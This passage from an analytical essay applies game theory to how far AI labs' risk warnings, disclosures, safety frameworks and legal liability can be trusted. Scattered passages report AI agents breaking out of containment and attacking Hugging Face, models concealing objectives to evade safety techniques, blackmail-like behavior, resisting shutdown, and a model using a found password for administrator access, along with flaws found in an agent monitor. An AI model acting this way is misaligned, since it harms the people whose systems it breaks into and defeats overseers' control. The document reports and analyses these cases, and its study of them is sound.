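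Listeners can learn more from the points on which Huang and the labs that warn about AI risk agree. Both say that AI agents have broken out of their limits and that companies need better ways to stop them. Huang sells chips and benefits when people are calm about AI, so listeners would not expect him to volunteer this. The shared claims therefore deserve more trust than either side's claims about extinction.

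But Nvidia's interests partly overlap with the labs'. It has a safety product to sell, and Hong points out that more security against rogue agents would also increase demand for chips. Stan (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei's AI warnings at the White House* that Huang led a push at the White House to rename AI "super intelligence". A chipmaker gains if people think AI is both very powerful and controllable, so Nvidia disagrees with the labs about danger but shares their interest in making AI seem powerful.

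### Statements against the speaker's own interest

American courts generally exclude hearsay, but they allow some statements so damaging to the speaker that a reasonable person would not make them without believing them. Similarly, in the cheap-talk model, a lab that people expect to hide danger is most believable when it admits a serious problem.

Suppose a lab would admit a danger 30 percent of the time if it existed and 2 percent of the time if it didn't. A single admission would raise the regulator's estimate of the probability of danger from 20 percent to 79 percent, more than three separate warnings did in the earlier example. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why how rarely a speaker would say something falsely matters more than how many speakers say it.

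Clear cases are hard to find among the labs' public statements, because a statement can hurt a company with one audience and help it with another. General warnings about extinction are the most doubtful, since investors may hear them as claims that the technology is powerful. Hubinger's remark that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence is better evidence, because it concerns a weakness of his own employer. Anthropic's disclosure that its models had broken into other organizations' systems is better still, because it could frighten customers and lead to lawsuits. But the victims of a break-in may find out anyway, so a company has less to lose by disclosing it first.

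A reassurance can also run against the speaker's interest. If Anthropic announced that a danger it had long warned about had turned out to be small, that would be much stronger evidence than a similar announcement from Nvidia.

### Why labs might disagree with the same evidence

Two honest executives can see the same test results and draw different conclusions. Suppose the results are four times as likely if AI is on a dangerous path as if it isn't. An executive who began by thinking the chance of danger was 1 percent should now think it is about 4 percent, and one who began at 20 percent should now think it is 50 percent. The first could reasonably call the danger remote while the second calls it an emergency. All of the comparisons above leave this out and treat a company's statement as a sign of what it has observed, because everyone in the models starts with the same beliefs.

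Companies may also disagree because they earn money differently. A developer that publishes its models can't withdraw them later, so a rule requiring control over a model after its release would hurt it far more than a company that keeps its models on its own servers. Listeners would therefore learn little about the danger from its opposition to such a rule. Huang's main business is chips, so he is less likely than a lab's chief executive to have seen how that lab's unreleased models behaved in testing. If he hasn't seen that evidence, he can't reveal it, whatever his incentives are.

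Employees' views also reflect who chooses to work at each company. People who fear AI have joined Anthropic to make AI safer, and people who think the fear is silly have reason to work elsewhere. A hundred worried employees at Anthropic are therefore not a hundred independent witnesses, and neither are a hundred calm employees at a company that attracts calm people. This self-selection has less effect on a survey of academics, like the one by Grace and colleagues.

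Changes of position avoid some of these problems. If a company's statements change while its starting beliefs, business and staff stay the same, new evidence is a more likely explanation. Meta's shift is a weak example because LeCun has left the company, and the change may reflect new people more than new evidence. Huang kept the same job, and between July and late September he went from dismissing "science fiction" to releasing software against rogue agents. In between, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed break-ins by their models. His change could reflect those disclosures or his company's interest in selling the software.

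## What changes when a lab can show evidence or commit to a reporting rule?

In every model so far, a lab could say whatever it liked about its systems, and listeners could judge its statements only by its interests. Some labs may also have evidence that they can withhold but not fake, such as test records that an outsider can check. Economists call showing such evidence verifiable disclosure. A lab may also commit, before testing a system, to a rule for how it will test and what it will report. Economists call influencing listeners this way Bayesian persuasion.

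### Why silence counts as bad news

Suppose a lab knows the danger *t* and always wants the lightest restriction it can get. Its claims about *t* would not change the restriction if it had no way to prove them. But a lab that can prove its findings ends up revealing all of them. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published this argument in 1981.

If the regulator treats silence as uninformative and sets its usual restriction of 0.5, a lab that finds any *t* below 0.5 does better by showing its evidence, so only labs above 0.5 stay silent. A regulator that works this out should respond to silence with 0.75, the average for those labs. But then labs between 0.5 and 0.75 also do better by showing their evidence, and the right response to silence rises to 0.875. This continues until the regulator responds to silence with a ban and every lab with anything better to show has shown it. Economists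 call this unraveling.

The size of the lab's bias doesn't matter here, whereas in the cheap-talk example a bias of 0.25 was enough to end all communication. The regulator doesn't have to trust the lab, but it does have to know that the evidence exists, that the lab can show it at little cost, and the direction of the lab's bias.

Suppose instead that the regulator thinks a lab is equally likely to want the lightest rules or the strictest. Labs that want light rules show any *t* below 0.5 and hide the rest, while labs that want strict rules show any *t* above 0.5. The silent labs then have an average *t* of 0.5, so the regulator has no reason to change its response, and half of the evidence stays hidden. Doubt about the direction of a lab's bias therefore makes disclosure less informative, although it made cheap talk more informative in the earlier example.

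Unraveling also requires listeners to be suspicious of silence. Small investors took analysts' ratings literally, and much of the public may likewise infer nothing from a lab's silence. Suppose a lab cares about its audience's average reaction, and a quarter of the audience responds to silence with 0.5. Labs that find *t* above 0.8 will then withhold their evidence, even if everyone else is suspicious.

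### When the lab may have nothing to show

A lab may be silent because it never ran the test, and it usually can't prove this. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that this possibility is enough to stop the unraveling. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) make the same assumption in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*.

Suppose three labs in four have evidence and the regulator can't tell which ones. In equilibrium, labs that find *t* above ⅔ stay silent. Of every 100 labs, 25 have no evidence, and their average *t* is 0.5. Another 25 have evidence but withhold it, and their average is 0.83. Because the regulator can't distinguish the two groups, it responds to silence with their combined average of ⅔. A lab that knows *t* is 0.95 therefore gets a restriction of ⅔ by staying silent.

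More generally, let *q* be the chance that a lab has evidence and *s* the regulator's response to silence. A lab hides any *t* above *s*, and *s* must equal the average *t* among all silent labs. Working this out gives

*qs*² − 2*s* + 1 = 0, so *s* = (1 − √(1 − *q*))/*q*.

| Chance that the lab has evidence | Response to silence | Share of labs with evidence that hide it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.59 | 41% |
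| 75% | 0.67 | 33% |
| 90% | 0.76 | 24% |
| 99% | 0.91 | 9% |
| 100% | 1 | none |

Even if a regulator is 99 percent sure that a lab has evidence, the remaining doubt lets the worst 9 percent of labs hide theirs. The regulator could remove that doubt by requiring the test, or by placing someone inside the company who knows which tests the lab has run.

Protecting trade secrets is another innocent reason for labs to stay silent. Suppose a lab that shows its evidence helps its competitors, which hurts the lab as much as 0.1 of extra restriction would. Labs above some cutoff *x* stay silent, so the regulator responds to silence with a restriction of (*x* + 1)/2. A lab at the cutoff is indifferent when *x* + 0.1 equals (*x* + 1)/2, so *x* is 0.8. The most dangerous fifth of labs stay silent and get a restriction of 0.9. If showing evidence instead hurts a lab as much as *k* of extra restriction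 would, the cutoff is 1 − 2*k*, and no lab shows anything when *k* is 0.5.

### When other labs have evidence too

Milgrom and John Roberts showed in 1986 that competition can protect a listener who isn't suspicious enough. If two parties with opposed interests hold the same evidence, one of them gains by showing whatever the other leaves out. AI labs fit this description poorly, because a lab rarely has the test records of a rival's unreleased model.

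Labs hold separate evidence on shared questions, such as how dangerous a new training method is. Kartik, Lee and Suen studied this case. If a lab loses nothing by showing or hiding evidence, adding a second lab doesn't change how much the first one shows. If it loses something by doing either, a second lab does change how much it shows. This follows from their theorem that when two people hold different beliefs, each expects new evidence, on average, to bring the other closer to their own view.

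The lab that finds *t* = 0.8 would accept a loss of 0.1 to correct a regulator that would otherwise assume 0.9. If a second lab is about to publish, the first expects the new evidence to move the regulator part of the way toward 0.8 anyway. Disclosing is then no longer worth the loss, so the first lab stays silent. Kartik and colleagues found that this effect can leave the listener worse off with two senders than with one, even if the two have opposite biases.

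The effect reverses when hiding evidence hurts the lab, for example because a whistleblower might expose it. A lab that hides bad results hopes the regulator will overrate its model, but it expects other labs' evidence to correct that mistake. Each lab therefore shows more as more labs join in. AI companies usually justify their secrecy by saying that disclosure would hurt them commercially, which fits the less hopeful case, where each lab shows less as more labs join in.

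Evidence also changes what happens when a lab faces two audiences. In cheap talk, a lab can be honest when a rival and a regulator listen together, even if neither could trust what it said in private. In *Lobbying with two audiences*, Koessler (2008) found that this never happens when senders can certify their statements. One possible reason is that the lab no longer needs the second listener to be credible. In private, the regulator can take silence as a sign of danger and the rival can take it as a sign of safety, and either response gives the lab a reason to show its evidence.

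Koessler found that the opposite can happen, where a lab reveals everything in private but not in public. The regulator and the rival both see public silence, and since they know the same things, they should draw the same conclusion from it. A lab with a safe model may keep quiet to slow its rival if they take silence to mean danger, and a lab with a dangerous model may keep quiet to avoid regulation if they take it to mean safety. The lab is always better off with public communication in this case, so a lab that would rather publish than brief a regulator privately isn't necessarily being open.

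### Choosing a test before seeing the result

Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow introduced Bayesian persuasion in 2011, almost three decades after Crawford and Sobel's paper on cheap talk. *Algorithmic Cheap Talk* (Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues, 2024) explains that the fundamental difference between the two models is whether the sender can commit. In Bayesian persuasion, the sender fixes a rule that links states to messages before it sees the state, and must follow that rule even when it dislikes the result.

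Suppose a new model is dangerous with probability 0.4. The lab always wants to release it, but the regulator allows release only if its own estimate of that probability is 0.2 or less after reading the lab's report. If the lab can only talk, the regulator's estimate stays at 0.4, and it blocks the model every time.

Now let the lab commit to a test, and to publishing the result, before it knows whether the model is dangerous. It chooses a lenient test that passes every safe model and 37.5 percent of dangerous ones. For 100 models, the results are:

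| | Pass, so the regulator releases it | Fail, so the regulator blocks it |
|---|---|---|
| Safe (60 models) | 60 | 0 |
| Dangerous (40 models) | 15 | 25 |

Of the 75 models that pass, 15 are dangerous. That is exactly 20 percent, so the regulator releases all 75. If the test were any more lenient, more than 20 percent of the passing models would be dangerous, and the regulator would ignore a pass.

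Kamenica and Gentzkow's general method starts with a graph of the lab's payoff against the regulator's belief. Here the payoff is 1 for any belief up to 0.2 and 0 above that. A test can split the starting belief of 0.4 into any set of beliefs that average 0.4, such as 0.2 three-quarters of the time and 1 otherwise. The lab's highest expected payoff is therefore the height, at 0.4, of the lowest concave curve that never goes below the graph. That curve falls in a straight line from 1 at a belief of 0.2 to 0 at a belief of 1, so its height at 0.4 is 0.75.

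Commitment has made the lab's words credible enough to act on, raising releases from none to 75 in 100, but the regulator has gained nothing. A regulator that allows releases only up to a 0.2 chance of danger must think one dangerous release does as much harm as four safe ones do good, so let each safe release be worth 1 to it and each dangerous release −4. The 60 safe models add 60 and the 15 dangerous ones subtract 60, for a total of 0, the same as from blocking everything. A test that perfectly separated safe models from dangerous ones would have given the regulator 60.

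The regulator can recover most of that value if it also commits itself. If it announces in advance a danger limit below 0.2, the lab has to choose a stricter test, because passing the old one would no longer be enough for release.

| Highest danger the regulator accepts | Dangerous models that pass the lab's test | Regulator's gain per 100 models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 37.5% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 16.7% | 33 |
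| 0.05 | 7.9% | 47 |
| 0 | none | 60 |

The regulator may find it hard to commit to enforcing its limit. With a limit of 0.1, it would have to block a model with a danger of 0.15, even though it judges that releasing the model would do more good than harm. A lab that expected the regulator to give in would keep its lenient test.

Rival persuaders can also make the information more useful. Gentzkow and Kamenica found in 2017 that competition can't reduce what the listener learns, as long as each persuader can add any further test to what the others reveal. Suppose a competitor wants the regulator to block the lab's models and can test them itself. It could test the 75 that passed in a way that proves a few of them are safe. The chance that any one of the rest is dangerous would then rise just above 0.2, and the regulator would block them. The lab would respond by testing the blocked models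 again. One side or the other has a reason to run another test until the regulator knows exactly which models are dangerous.

Two labs that both want release have no such conflict. They could settle on the same lenient test, and the regulator would learn nothing from it. A lab that wants to discredit a rival's unreleased model cannot test it.

### Safety frameworks as reporting rules

Most large AI companies have published a safety framework, a policy on which dangerous capabilities they will test for and what they will do if they find them. Nominally, this is the kind of rule that Bayesian persuasion requires, because the company writes it before it knows how the next model will behave. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks published by late 2025 against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation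 and nuclear power.

Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and the AI company Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. Stelling and colleagues accept that a young field may naturally score low on such a scale. But a company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent.

In judging commitment, the companies' wording matters more than their scores. Most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps like pausing development, and left it unclear who makes the final decision. All scored below 25 percent on stating how much risk they would tolerate, and their thresholds often relied on words like "severe" that nobody can measure. Some companies later weakened their commitments without giving clear reasons. Stelling and colleagues conclude that outsiders can hardly predict what a company will decide or tell whether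 it has kept its commitments.

A lab can persuade a regulator even if it doesn't always follow its reporting rule. Suppose the lab in the example sometimes overrides its test and announces a pass regardless of the result. The regulator can still act on a pass if no more than 37.5 percent of dangerous models get one, so the lab could override the test more than a third of the time if the test were strict enough to compensate. If it did so more often than that, the regulator would go back to blocking everything. To use a framework in this way, a regulator would need some idea of how often "may consider" leads to action, and the frameworks don't include that information. They also show only what companies have promised, and a company may be more careful in practice than its framework requires.

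### Evaluators inside the company

A lab that can't bind itself can let outsiders check what it does. Under the pledge Amodei made in September, outside evaluators would check whether Anthropic followed its own safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. He called this the key step in making any commitment to pace development verifiable, and compared it with the supervisors who work alongside employees at some banks. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds a technical reason for giving outsiders this access. Outsiders used to test mainly the finished model shortly before release, and such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development.

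Anthropic reported on October 15, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. But Anthropic can require METR to redact information in categories defined beforehand, and Anthropic decides what falls into them. It can therefore limit how much of the evidence behind METR's conclusions the public sees.

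This distinction mattered within weeks. On November 5, METR published an assessment based on eleven weeks of work at Anthropic that had started before the pledge. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have been surprising. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could speed up other developers.

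METR had secured the right to reveal that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. That removes the doubt in Dye's model about whether the evidence exists. It doesn't restart the unraveling, though, because protecting a trade secret is an innocent reason to hide good and bad results alike. METR had also planned to examine how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic withdrew this check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. A suspicious listener would infer that the division looked bad, but Anthropic could have had the same innocent reason, since it treats computing information in general as commercially sensitive.

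The evaluators' access exposed a public statement that was less informative than it could have been. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, the company said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the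 company's early warning threshold. Readers who had only the public version could not tell how close the judgment was.

Genuine evidence can also prove little. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February case that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The case relied partly on a survey of how staff used the model. METR found the sample too small and the questions too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no." METR still agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests. Unraveling assumes that everyone agrees on what a piece of evidence means, but here two sets of experts disagreed about how much the same survey showed.

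Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to confirm or refute, so evaluators should concentrate on producing evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Outside scientists could then judge the evaluators as well as the labs. Anthropic's redactions left these scientists little to judge, and METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal.

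Readers who can't see the evidence have to rely on METR's word, which is also cheap talk. METR's interests are much closer to the public's than a lab's are. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic, and that a team member who received a job offer from the company declined it and had a colleague review their work. But METR notes that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it isn't one at all, because METR has too few people, close social ties to the labs, and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke.

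Gyges is right about the authority, because Anthropic can end METR's access, whereas a bank can't send its supervisors home. But Anthropic would struggle to do so quietly, since METR would presumably disclose it and the public would have reason to take that as bad news. METR has also published findings that a company would not have chosen to advertise. After a three-week exercise inside OpenAI, METR and the research group Redwood Research reported weaknesses in the system that monitors the company's AI agents. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified the fixes.

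Anthropic has promised a proposal by December 15 on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including how to fund them and protect their access and independence. A legal right of entry would turn the pledge into a commitment the company could not withdraw, but it would not by itself settle who decides what to redact.

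## Do reputation and legal penalties make risk statements more credible?

Evaluators like METR never check most of what labs say about catastrophic risk. Listeners may still have reason to trust a claim that nobody can check today if the lab would suffer later for having lied. People might stop believing the lab, or a court might fine it.

### Telling the truth in order to be believed later

Joel Sobel, who co-developed the original cheap-talk model, studied reputation in *A Theory of Credibility* (1985). In his model, a listener hears from the same speaker many times but doesn't know whether the speaker is a friend, who wants what the listener wants, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. After each statement, the listener finds out whether it was true, so an enemy who lies is exposed and loses all credibility. An enemy therefore does better to tell the truth for a while, as a friend would,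 and wait to lie until the stakes are high enough.

Suppose trust is worth 1 to a lab in every period, and the lab values a gain next period at 0.9 of the same gain today. If a lie is exposed today, the lab loses the value of trust in every later period, which is 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 and so on, or 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9 in total. Such a lie is worth telling only if it gains the lab more than 9.

A record of honesty is weaker evidence than it seems. If a regulator thinks a lab is equally likely to be a friend, which would always tell the truth, or an enemy, which would tell the truth half the time on minor matters, then after three true statements it should be 89 percent sure that the lab is a friend. But an enemy that had told the truth three times would have earned the same trust, and its next lie would do more damage. The regulator also needs to consider how much more the lab could gain by lying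 now than it could before.

The threat to stop listening is doubtful. Kivinen and Kuzmics (2025), in *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk*, compare it to a parent's warning to a child that one lie will end all trust. The parent doesn't want to carry out the threat, because ignoring the child hurts both of them. A regulator has the same problem. In the earlier example with a bias of 0.1, ignoring the lab would raise the regulator's expected error from 0.031 to 0.083.

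Kivinen and Kuzmics proved that if the two sides can renegotiate after a lie, the listener can't get close to the result that a believable threat would bring. They can still sustain a compromise in which the speaker tells the truth and the listener gives it part of what it wants. The listener punishes a lie by continuing to listen but responding to some of the news in a way that hurts the speaker more than the listener. A regulator could do this by requiring the same reports as before but temporarily setting stricter rules than the reports justify.

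### Why catastrophic risk strains reputation

Both models assume that the truth comes out after every statement and that there will be many more statements. Either assumption may fail for catastrophic risk. If a lab says a system is safe and the system then kills everyone, nobody is left to distrust the lab. Even without a disaster, executives who expect AI to transform the world within a few years have less reason to protect their standing with today's regulators.

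The table shows how large a gain would make a lie worthwhile in the numerical example if the lab thinks its reputation might soon stop mattering or the lie might go undiscovered.

| Chance that each period is the last in which trust matters | Chance that listeners discover the lie | Gain above which lying pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 9.0 |
| 0 | 30% | 2.7 |
| 20% | 100% | 2.6 |
| 20% | 30% | 0.8 |

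Warnings are also hard to verify when people act on them. If a lab warns of a danger and the government removes it, no disaster follows, but none would have followed a false warning either. The outcome therefore doesn't show whether the warning was true, yet people tend to count it against the speaker. For example, programmers warned before 2000 that computers storing years as two digits would fail at the turn of the century. Companies and governments spent years and many billions of dollars on repairs, little went wrong, and many people now remember the episode as a false alarm.

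A fair judge of a warning would look at places that took no precautions. Some countries that spent little on the Y2K problem also had few failures, which suggests that at least part of the alarm was excessive. The same comparison for AI would require a lab that ignored the warning, and if the danger was extinction, even one such lab could cause it.

### Honest labs that tone down their warnings

Stephen Morris's *Political Correctness* (2001) showed that reputation can also make an honest speaker lie. His example is a social scientist who concludes that an affirmative-action policy is a mistake but doesn't say so because the policymaker might take her for a racist. She wants exactly what the policymaker wants, and she lies so that he will listen to her in the future.

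A lab that fears being accused of hype is in a similar position. Suppose a regulator thinks a lab is equally likely to be honest or to warn about every model, whatever the risk. Half of new models are dangerous, and an honest lab reports the result of a test that is right 80 percent of the time. Later, everyone learns whether the model was dangerous. The table gives the probability that the regulator should then assign to the lab being honest.

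| | Model turns out dangerous | Model turns out safe |
|---|---|---|
| Lab warned | 44% | 17% |
| Lab reassured | 100% | 100% |

Only honest labs ever reassure, so a lab that reassured and was wrong is trusted more than one that warned and was right. An honest lab whose test shows danger can expect a trust level of 39 percent if it warns and 100 percent if it doesn't. If full trust is worth 10 to the lab in later decisions, the lab expects to lose 6.1 by warning. It will warn only if getting the present decision right is worth more than that.

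Morris proved that when advisers care enough about their reputations, their advice conveys no information. If honest labs stop warning to protect their reputations, the only warnings come from labs that exaggerate risk, and nobody should act on them. Reassurances also convey nothing, because honest labs give them regardless of what they find.

If people suspect a lab of hiding danger, they distrust its reassurances instead of its warnings, so an honest lab may exaggerate the risk to avoid sounding like a cigarette company. In 2026 the public suspected labs of both hype and concealment, so the pressures to understate and to exaggerate risk should have partly offset each other. Morris's effect is hard to detect because outsiders can't see the warnings a lab decides not to give. Jacob Coxon evidently expected to be accused of hype, since he denied in his resignation posts that they were a marketing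 stunt. But he, Hubinger and Amodei all gave their warnings despite the risk of that accusation.

### Crying wolf and GPT-2

Critics who accuse AI labs of raising false alarms usually start with GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI released only a small version at first, saying the full model could help people produce fake news, impersonate others online and automate spam and phishing. Some researchers accused the company of seeking publicity. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had so far seen no strong evidence of misuse. Anyone can now run far more capable models at home.

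The case supports a narrower criticism than the one critics make. OpenAI worried about spam and propaganda, and did not predict a catastrophe. It called the staged release an experiment and admitted that it wasn't sure the decision was right. Nine months of experience suggested that the caution was excessive for that model, but the concern was more premature than mistaken. In September 2026, Ortutay reports, Anthropic disclosed that it had blocked attempts to use its models for cyberattacks, surveillance and research that could have led to biological weapons. Still, someone who took precautions in 2019 because of OpenAI's warning would have gained little from them.

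Critics also count requests for caution as failed predictions. The open letter of March 2023 asked labs to pause for six months, and the one-sentence statement that May asked governments to make extinction risk a priority. Neither gave a date for any event.

A year without a catastrophe does not refute a warning about probabilities, as defenders of such warnings usually point out. Hubinger's figure of 10 percent within a decade is about 1 percent a year if the risk is spread evenly. A listener who initially considers that estimate and zero risk equally likely to be correct should still be 49.7 percent confident in the estimate after one such year, and 47 percent confident after ten.

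Sensible caution also produces false alarms. If a disaster would do 100 times as much harm as the precaution against it, the precaution is worth taking whenever the chance of disaster is above 1 percent. Unlike the boy in the fable, who had seen no wolf, a lab that warned at that threshold would be right to do so every time, even though no disaster would follow 99 of every 100 warnings.

But if ten quiet years hardly count against a forecast, they can't do much to build the forecaster's reputation for accuracy either, and reputation was supposed to keep the forecaster honest. A lab that wanted a testable record would have to make bolder predictions over shorter periods. If it gave a 50 percent chance that AI agents would shut down a national payment system within a year, a year without a shutdown should lower an evenly split listener's confidence in the forecast from 50 to 33 percent.

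### When lying has a price

Reputation affects what listeners believe next time. Lying can also carry a direct penalty, such as a fine, the work of faking evidence, or a bad conscience. In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, Kartik (2008) added such a penalty to Crawford and Sobel's model and found that nearly every speaker exaggerates, but listeners are not systematically fooled.

In the earlier example, a lab wants the regulator's restriction to be 0.1 above the true danger, *t*. Now suppose the lab also loses *k* times the square of the difference between *t* and the figure it reports. With *k* = 1, a lab that finds a danger of 0.4 reports about 0.5. The regulator expects this and sets the restriction at 0.4. The lab gains nothing from exaggerating, but it would do worse by reporting honestly. If it reported 0.4, the regulator would assume the figure was inflated and set the restriction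 at 0.3, and the lab's total loss would be 0.04 instead of 0.02.

Listeners can't undo all of the exaggeration, because no lab can report more than 1. With *k* = 1, every lab that finds more than about 0.86 reports 1, and the regulator can't tell these labs apart. The table applies Kartik's model to the example with different values of *k*.

| Weight on lying (*k*) | What a lab that finds 0.4 reports | Labs that all report 1 | Regulator's expected squared error |
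|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.74 | Top 38% | 0.0045 |
| 1 | 0.50 | Top 14% | 0.0002 |
| 4 | 0.43 | Top 4% | Below 0.0001 |

Even a modest penalty for lying greatly reduces the regulator's error. With no penalty, the error was at least 0.031, about seven times the error in the first row. The strongest warning a lab can give about AI is that it could cause human extinction. If every alarmed lab already warns of extinction, a lab with exceptional evidence can't convey it by giving a stronger warning.

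The regulator can only discount a report correctly if it knows the lab's bias and the penalty the lab faces for lying. The penalty also has to grow with the size of the lie, because a lab that was going to pay a flat fine anyway might as well tell the biggest lie available. In an extension of the model, Kartik lets the speaker be vague or silent without penalty. When the conflict of interest is large, raising the penalty for lying moves the outcome from babbling toward full disclosure, but only because listeners treat silence as bad news.

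### What California punishes

California's SB 53 penalizes some lies about catastrophic risk. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* forbids developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose ones) to make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers (those with more than $500 million in annual revenue) also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own published safety frameworks. The section exempts a statement only if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances, so a sincere but unreasonable claim can still break the law.

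California (2025) set the penalty in a separate section, at up to $1 million per violation depending on severity. The penalty applies only to large developers, and only the attorney general can sue for it. A smaller company that lied would break the law but could not be fined under this section.

According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, amendments to the bill added the good-faith exemption and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Anthropic, which supported the bill, took in $1 million about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. A fine of that size can't deter a lie that would protect a major product, but a court's finding that a lab had lied might deter one by damaging the lab's reputation.

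On its face, the ban covers exaggeration as well as false reassurance. But an executive who puts the risk of extinction at 10 percent could defend the figure as reasonable by citing the survey by Grace and colleagues. Depending on how the question was worded, 38 to 51 percent of the researchers surveyed gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. A false claim that engineers monitor every test of a dangerous model is easier to punish, because company records can show whether they did.

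California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the company's claims about its own safety practices. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. The state calls those assurances misleading because OpenAI's agents broke out and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days, and OpenAI, by its own account, learned of this only when Hugging Face told it. The state also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint's caption cites California's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. No court has ruled on the allegations yet.

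In its complaint, the state treats OpenAI's warnings differently from its reassurances. It argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. The prospect of such lawsuits gives labs a reason to keep quiet, but it should also make the warnings they do give more credible, because a lab with nothing to warn about would be foolish to create evidence against itself.

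A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a LessWrong post, worried that the law's ban on false statements gives companies a reason to say nothing about catastrophic risk, since any remark could turn out to be actionable. Another reply noted that SB 53 also requires developers to publish their frameworks and summaries of their risk assessments, which stops a large lab from going completely silent. As the commenter then pointed out, this requirement doesn't cover interviews and blog posts, which remain optional. Labs can also redact the required documents to protect trade secrets or security, but they must describe what they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years.

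### What securities law punishes

Federal securities law protects investors from misleading statements. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 makes a company liable if the registration statement for its shares contains an untrue statement of a material fact, or leaves out a material fact that the rules required or that readers needed to avoid being misled. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. Investors suing under Section 11 don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them.

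Rule 10b-5, under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, can apply to statements outside filings, including a chief executive's essay, if they are connected with the buying or selling of securities. Investors who sue have to prove that the speaker intended to deceive or was reckless, and that the falsehood caused their loss. Anthropic's essays carry more legal risk now that the public can trade its shares.

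Securities law does little to penalize inaccurate forecasts. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact just because it proves wrong, though it can mislead if the speaker hides facts that undercut it. Courts are stricter about past events. Federal appeals courts have let investors sue companies for warning that something "could" happen when it already had. This gives a lab a strong reason to tell investors about past accidents.

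The amount investors can recover depends on what they lost on the shares, so a false reassurance that endangered the public without moving the share price would cost the company nothing under these laws. Before Anthropic's prospectus came out, The State of AI, a small news outlet, wrote that securities law treats financial loss as the worst outcome and so has no settled language for a product that might kill the investors. The outlet expected Anthropic to describe the danger in more conventional terms. It also noted that if the company played the danger down, Hubinger would be on record contradicting the filing.

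### Anthropic's prospectus beside its essays

Anthropic reworded some of its warnings for its IPO filing but kept the most alarming phrase. The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026) reported on September 29 that the company planned to caution investors about "catastrophic or existential risks." The same words appeared in the public version four weeks later. According to Nolan, Anthropic also acknowledged that people inside the company share the concern. The table compares other passages with what Anthropic's people had said elsewhere.

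| Subject | Essays and public remarks | Prospectus |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Amodei: a 10 to 25 percent chance; Hubinger: more than 10 percent within a decade | AI could pose "existential risks to humanity," particularly if people misuse it or give it great autonomy |
| AI agents out of control | A swarm might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months | AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale" |
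| AI that improves itself | To be pursued "very carefully, if at all" | Progress could go "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models" |

The risk factors that Ortutay, Nolan and Mills quote include no probabilities or dates. They also tend to end with the company's finances, as in the warning that failing to keep up with its own models could harm its business. This somewhat supports Mowshowitz's view that the filing downplays the danger.

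The prospectus is specific, however, about the company's own systems. According to Nolan, Anthropic told investors that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment might decline. It also said that its models do a growing share of its safety research, and that misaligned behavior could undermine that work. Mills reports that the company admitted that AI models, including its own, had behaved in ways resembling blackmail and had tried to resist being shut down. In one of the break-ins Anthropic disclosed, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then changed system settings and opened someone's personal information.

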